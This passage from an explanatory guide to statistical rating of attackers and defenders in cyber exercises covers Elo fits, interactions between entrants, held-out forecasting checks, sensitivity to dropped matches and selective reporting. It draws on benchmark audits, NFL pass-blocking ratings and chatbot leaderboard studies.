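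| Attacker A | 9 wins, 3 losses | 3 wins, 9 losses | 12 wins, 12 losses |
| Attacker B | 3 wins, 9 losses | 9 wins, 3 losses | 12 wins, 12 losses |

The fit rates the attackers as equal and the teams as equal, and forecasts a 50% chance in every pairing. The real chances are 75% in some pairings and 25% in others. East's coach would wrongly conclude from the ratings that it makes no difference which attacker the team prepares for.

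An incomplete schedule would give a different wrong answer. If A had never played West, the fit would put A 382 Elo points above B, because A did better against East, the only team that both had met. If A had never played East, B would lead by 382 points. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) measures how far a game departs from the model by splitting the log-odds into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic remainder. In the table above, ratings explain none of the log-odds.

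However, small samples produce remainders by chance. With 12 matches per pairing, and given how many matches each participant won overall, luck alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 0.3% of the time. With only four matches per pairing, split 3–1 or 1–3 in the same way, the figure would be 28%.

### Evidence from simulated networks

The best evidence on interactions comes from simulators, where software defenders can play thousands of episodes. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited a benchmark in which software agents defend a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. The researchers ran the two defenders that others most often use for comparison, first against the benchmark's standard attacker and then against one they call Wrecker, which takes control of machines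 faster and spends more of its time disrupting them:

| Defender | Standard attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL | −136.43 | −842.76 |
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1115.65 |

A score on this benchmark therefore means little unless the table names the attacker. But these four scores are not evidence that the defenders' ranking depends on the attacker. Both defenders lost about six times as much against Wrecker as against the standard attacker, and H-MARL stayed ahead. KEEP's loss was 1.37 times H-MARL's against the standard attacker and 1.32 times against Wrecker, so the ratio hardly changed, although the gap grew from 51 to 273 points.

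An organiser should look for interactions in the log-odds, not in the win percentages, because the gap between two attackers' percentages can change even without an interaction. If one attacker wins 50% of its matches against a weak team and another wins 25%, their expected win rates against a much stronger team are about 10% and 4% under the two-pool model. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 6, but the ratio of the odds is 3 in both cases.

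Defenders' rankings on the same benchmark sometimes change with the attacker. In *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), the defender that scored best of four against the standard attacker (−132.63) came third against another attacker. It scored −598.09, while the two defenders ahead of it scored −435.84 and −498.74.

The order of the attackers can also depend on the network. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compares two designs for an AI attacker, one built on reinforcement learning and the other on language models, in two simulators and 18 configurations. The better design depended on the environment. Giving each range its own attacker advantage μ would not account for a change in order, because μ moves all attackers up or down together. If the order differs between two ranges by more than chance would explain, the organiser needs separate ratings for each.

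Rice and colleagues also measured how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Four sets of 100 episodes with the same KEEP defender, on the same simulated scenarios, gave averages up to 14.9 points apart. The top two entries on the benchmark's leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. An organiser of a live exercise can run a similar check by entering one attacker twice under different names. With ten even matches for each copy, the gap between their ratings has a standard error of 155 points, so a 200-point gap would not be unusual. Seeing such a gap between identical attackers may make readers more cautious than a column of standard errors would.

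### Models that allow for interactions

Several rating systems can represent a pattern like the one between A, B, East and West. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo in 2018, which gives each player several numbers instead of one. A two-pool version with one extra number for each participant is

log-odds of an attacker win = μ + a − d + u × v

where u describes the attacker's style and v the team's. With all the ratings at zero, u at +1 for A and −1 for B, and v at +1.10 for East and −1.10 for West, the formula gives odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 in the right places. The style numbers are hard to read, because reversing the sign of every u and every v leaves the forecasts unchanged. Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, make a similar complaint about multidimensional ratings in general.

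Their own system keeps a single rating for each player and adds a small table of counter categories, which are types of player that do unusually well or badly against each other. After each match, the program adjusts the table's entry for the two players' categories, based on the difference between the result and the Elo forecast. It also moves each player towards the category that best fits how that player's results differ from the Elo forecasts. The final forecast is the Elo probability plus the table entry. If the Elo probability is 50% and the entry for "password attacker against a team that neglects accounts" is +25 percentage points, the forecast is 75%.

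Such systems need a great deal of data. Lin and Wu tested theirs on 100,000 simulated rounds of rock–paper–scissors, 1.3 million matches between 45 civilizations in a strategy game, and 10 million matches between 91 decks in the card game Hearthstone. An exercise in which eight attackers each meet six teams once has 48 matches, and the number of unknowns soon approaches that:

| Model | Unknown numbers |
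|---|---|
| Two-pool ratings | 13 |
| Ratings and one interaction between categories chosen in advance | 14 |
| Ratings and a style number for each participant | 24 |
| A separate probability for every pairing | 48 |

In tests by Tang and colleagues, simple ratings forecast better than more complex methods when data were sparse. They measured error by log loss, on which lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.693. In tennis, with about 52 matches per player, Elo scored 0.624, a multidimensional system 0.637 and a table of every pair's past results 0.682, barely better than always forecasting 50%. In Hearthstone, with about 4,600 matches per deck, Elo did worst at 0.690, while the other two both scored 0.685.

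A live exercise usually yields enough data for the second row of the table at most. Before play, the organiser sorts the attackers into two types by method and the teams into two types by, say, their monitoring tools, then adds one term for the combination. If each of the four combinations has 12 matches at about even odds, the standard error of the interaction is about 200 Elo points. The interaction in the example is 763 points, because A leads B by 382 against East and trails by 382 against West. The organiser could detect an interaction that large, but not one of 200 points.

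Organisers have to fix the attacker and team types before the exercise. Eight attackers can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and six teams into two groups of three in 10 ways, which gives 350 combinations. An organiser who searches all of them after the exercise will almost certainly find one that looks convincing.

### Forecasting matches the model has not seen

A more general check is to fit the ratings to some of the matches, forecast the rest, and score the forecasts by log loss. The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A 90% forecast has a log loss of 0.11 if it comes true and 2.30 if it doesn't, so misplaced confidence raises the loss sharply. The ratings should at least give a lower average log loss than always forecasting the overall share of attacker wins.

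American football provides a good model for this test, because its line play also has two pools. A pass rusher tries to reach the quarterback, a blocker tries to stop him, and rushers never play against other rushers. Pipping-Gamón, Gebauer and colleagues, in *Opponent-Adjusted Evaluation of NFL Pass Blocking and Pass Rushing Performance*, rated 620 rushers and 348 blockers from 153,138 such contests in the 2021 season. A rusher won if he got closer to the quarterback than the blocker was within 2.5 seconds. Their model is

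log-odds of a rusher win = α + r − b + δD

which is the two-pool model with an extra term. D is 1 if a second blocker was helping and 0 otherwise. A penalty on squared coefficients provided the shrinkage.

The researchers put the contests in game order, fitted the model to the first 80% and forecast the remaining 30,628. For comparison, they used two simpler forecasts. One gave every contest the overall rate of rusher wins. The other combined the rusher's own win rate with the rate at which the blocker lost, after pulling both towards the average:

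| Forecast | Log loss | Improvement from using ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of rusher wins | 0.5636 | 1.21% |
| The two players' own records | 0.5582 | 0.25% |
| Two-pool ratings | 0.5568 | – |

A second model forecast whether a contest would end in a loss, a win, a hit on the quarterback or a sack. It improved on its two baselines by 1.20% and 0.24%, and the 95% interval for the smaller gain reached zero. Neither baseline accounted for help from a second blocker, which happened in 43% of contests, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from the ratings.

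Small gains don't make the ratings useless, because a single contest lasts a few seconds and depends heavily on luck, and most professional players are close in ability. Still, even with an average of about 250 contests per rusher and 440 per blocker, correcting for opponents improved only slightly on the players' raw records. An exercise with five matches per attacker is too small to demonstrate a gain of that size. Even if every match were independent, it would take at least 1,200 held-out matches to distinguish the larger improvement in the table from zero, and 5,700 for the smaller one.

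Differences between entrants in a cyber exercise may be wider than in professional football, which would make the test easier. Suppose that the ratings are exactly right, every match has a favourite with the same chance of winning, and the alternative is to forecast 50% each time. The number of matches needed before the gain reaches two standard errors is then:

| Favourite's true chance | Average gain in log loss | Matches needed |
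|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 390 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 90 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 33 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 13 |

Real ratings contain errors, so checking them takes more matches than checking error-free ratings would. Forty matches are therefore enough to confirm that an exercise's ratings forecast well only if most pairings are very one-sided.

With only 40 matches, it is better to leave out each match in turn, refit the ratings to the other 39 and forecast the missing one, which gives 40 forecasts. Holding out the last 20% would leave only eight matches to test on, all from the end of the exercise when the teams are tired. The leave-one-out fits need some shrinkage in case the missing match is an attacker's only defeat.

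Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. If forecasts from the ratings are clearly worse than using the overall attacker win rate for every match, the usual cause is too little shrinkage. With a very wide prior, three straight wins can lead to a forecast of 98%. If one such forecast fails, it adds 3.9 to the total log loss, which raises the average over 40 matches by 0.1. That is more than the ratings could improve the average if favourites win 70% of the time.

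Matches that share a team or a day are affected by some of the same chance factors, so the organiser should not treat all 40 forecasts as independent when calculating an error for the average. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole games instead of single contests. In an exercise, the organiser can resample whole teams, though the result will be rough with fewer than about ten teams.

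They also compared their ratings with the season's All-Pro selections, which sports journalists vote on. The ratings placed a random first-team blocker above a random blocker outside the first team 73.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for plain win rates. But none of the five first-team blockers was among the five highest-rated. An organiser can run a similar check by asking the referees to rank the teams before seeing any ratings. Disagreement doesn't prove the ratings wrong, since referees may be judging teamwork or reports, but it shows which matches are worth reviewing.

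### Leaving out one team at a time

Leaving out single matches is a weak test of the central assumption, because the team's other matches still influence the ratings used to forecast the omitted one. A stricter test is to leave out all of a team's matches. The fit then has no rating for that team, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a given attacker was to beat it, but it can still be used to rank the attackers by how likely they were to do so.

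Suppose that attackers A, B and C have ratings of +191, 0 and −191 from their matches against the other teams. Each played the left-out team once, and exactly one of them won. The team's strength cancels from the calculation, and the probability that a given attacker was the winner is its share of the three strengths:

P(A was the winner) = 3 / (3 + 1 + 1/3) = 69%

The figures for B and C are 23% and 8%. If the ratings carried no information, each would be 33%. The full check is:

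1. Remove one team's matches and refit the attackers' ratings to the rest. If the match graph falls apart, some comparisons between attackers depended entirely on that team.
2. Count how many of the removed matches the attackers won, and calculate how probable it was that those particular attackers would be the winners.
3. Do the same for every team, add up the log losses, and compare the total with that of a forecast in which all the attackers are equally strong.
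4. Note whether the order of the leading attackers changed when any one team was missing.

A team that beat every attacker, or lost to all of them, contributes nothing to the third step. Even with attackers spaced as widely as A, B and C, an exercise would need about 20 teams for the gain to reach two standard errors. The fourth step is more useful in a small exercise. If A leads only when East is included, the organiser can report that A did best because of its results against East, and readers can decide whether their own network resembles East's.

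Leaving out one attacker at a time, in the same way, shows whether the teams keep their order. This check matters most for a reference attacker that played every team, because a team that happened to know its methods would gain rating relative to all the others.

### Dropping matches to see whether the leader changes

A ranking can also depend on one or two results. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model on chatbot leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) was enough to replace GPT-4-1106-preview with GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model.

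Upsets can move a rating a long way because more surprising results change it more. Consider an attacker with five wins and five losses against average teams, on a range that gives neither side an advantage and with the teams' ratings held fixed. One more loss to an average team would lower its rating by 32 points, while a loss to a weak team that an average attacker beats nine times in ten would lower it by 61. Two such upsets, perhaps caused by an unlucky crash and a referee's doubtful ruling, could move an attacker several places down the list.

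A laptop can test for this in seconds. An exercise with 40 matches needs 40 refits to leave out each match once, and 780 to leave out every pair of matches. The organiser should record how often the leader changes and which matches are responsible. Some changes are likely in an exercise this small, because one match is 2.5% of the data. Two attackers that are nearly level will swap places easily, and the two GPT-4 versions were probably nearly level as well.

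The referee can recheck the logs of the influential matches for a range fault, an operator who gave too much help or an objective recorded in the wrong column. This review should follow the rules fixed before play and cover influential matches that helped the leader as well as those that hurt it. The referee should not remove a result just because it was surprising, since an unexpected defeat may be the only sign in the data that an attacker is weak against a certain kind of team.

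### When only the best attempt is reported

None of these checks can reveal matches that are missing from the record. Suppose that a company tries five versions of an attacker, all equally strong, and enters only the one with the best results. That version's rating will on average be 1.16 standard errors above its true strength. If each version played ten matches at even odds, the standard error is 110 points, so the expected exaggeration is 128 points. It grows with the number of attempts:

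| Equal versions tried | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In Elo points, with ten even matches each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 62 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 128 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 169 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 205 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose, and names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Part of the gain can be legitimate, because a company that tests ten different models may find one that is better. The researchers therefore also submitted several variants to the live site, and found that this could give a systematic advantage in the rankings even when the underlying models were identical.

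Researchers can use an unusually good run as a baseline without intending to mislead. Rice and colleagues found that their baseline run for H-MARL against Wrecker was the best of six runs of the same defender, 40 points above their average. The runs had a standard deviation of 28 points, so the best of six would be expected to be about 36 points above the true average.

To prevent selective reporting, the organiser should register every attacker before its first match and publish all the results, including those of attackers that withdrew. If a company has already used earlier trials to choose its entry, the organiser should rate the entry only on matches played after the choice, because the luck that helped it get selected doesn't affect those matches. Shrinkage also helps, but only if the fit includes every version the company tried. If it tried five versions with similar results, including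 all five would show that they hardly differ and pull the best one's rating towards the others. If the other four were missing, the data would contain no evidence of that similarity.

Organisers can make the same error with their analysis. Someone who tries three ways of scoring timeouts, two priors and two rules for void matches has 12 rankings to choose from, and may pick the one that looks most sensible, which is often the one they expected. Organisers can prevent this by writing down the main analysis before play, and can report the alternatives in an appendix.

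### When to publish a plain table instead

If every attacker has met every team equally often, the ratings rank each pool in the same order as win counts do, and a table of wins is easier to understand. Tang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single pool in which all pairings are equally likely.

A table is also better when the match graph is disconnected, when a strong interaction makes the order of the attackers depend on the team, or when changing a single match, the prior or the treatment of timeouts would change the leader. In the example with East and West, the four ratings are equal, but the four cells of the table show how the results differ.

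The table should have a row for each attacker and a column for each team, with the wins, losses and timeouts in each cell. It should include a column of overall win rates only if all the attackers faced the same mix of teams. Otherwise, readers will compare win rates against different opposition.

It also needs enough detail for others to compare it with later results. Rice and colleagues list four things readers must know about a score: the exact software version that produced it, how many runs there were and how much they varied, what the scoring rewarded and on which scenario, and which attacker the defender faced. They checked five published tables of results on their benchmark, and none gave all four. The scoring can matter more than it seems. About 40 of the 51 points between H-MARL and KEEP against the standard attacker came from a one-point penalty each time a defender restored a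 machine. The benchmark's published list of rewards left out this penalty. A column with the number of restorations would have shown its effect.

Ratings are worth publishing when the schedule was uneven, more than one chain of opponents connects the main contenders, and the ranking holds up under the checks. They are also the only way to forecast a pairing that nobody has played. The organiser can still print the table of results beside them. With ten attackers and ten teams, the table has 100 cells and fits on one page. Its empty cells show which forecasts depend on the formula alone.
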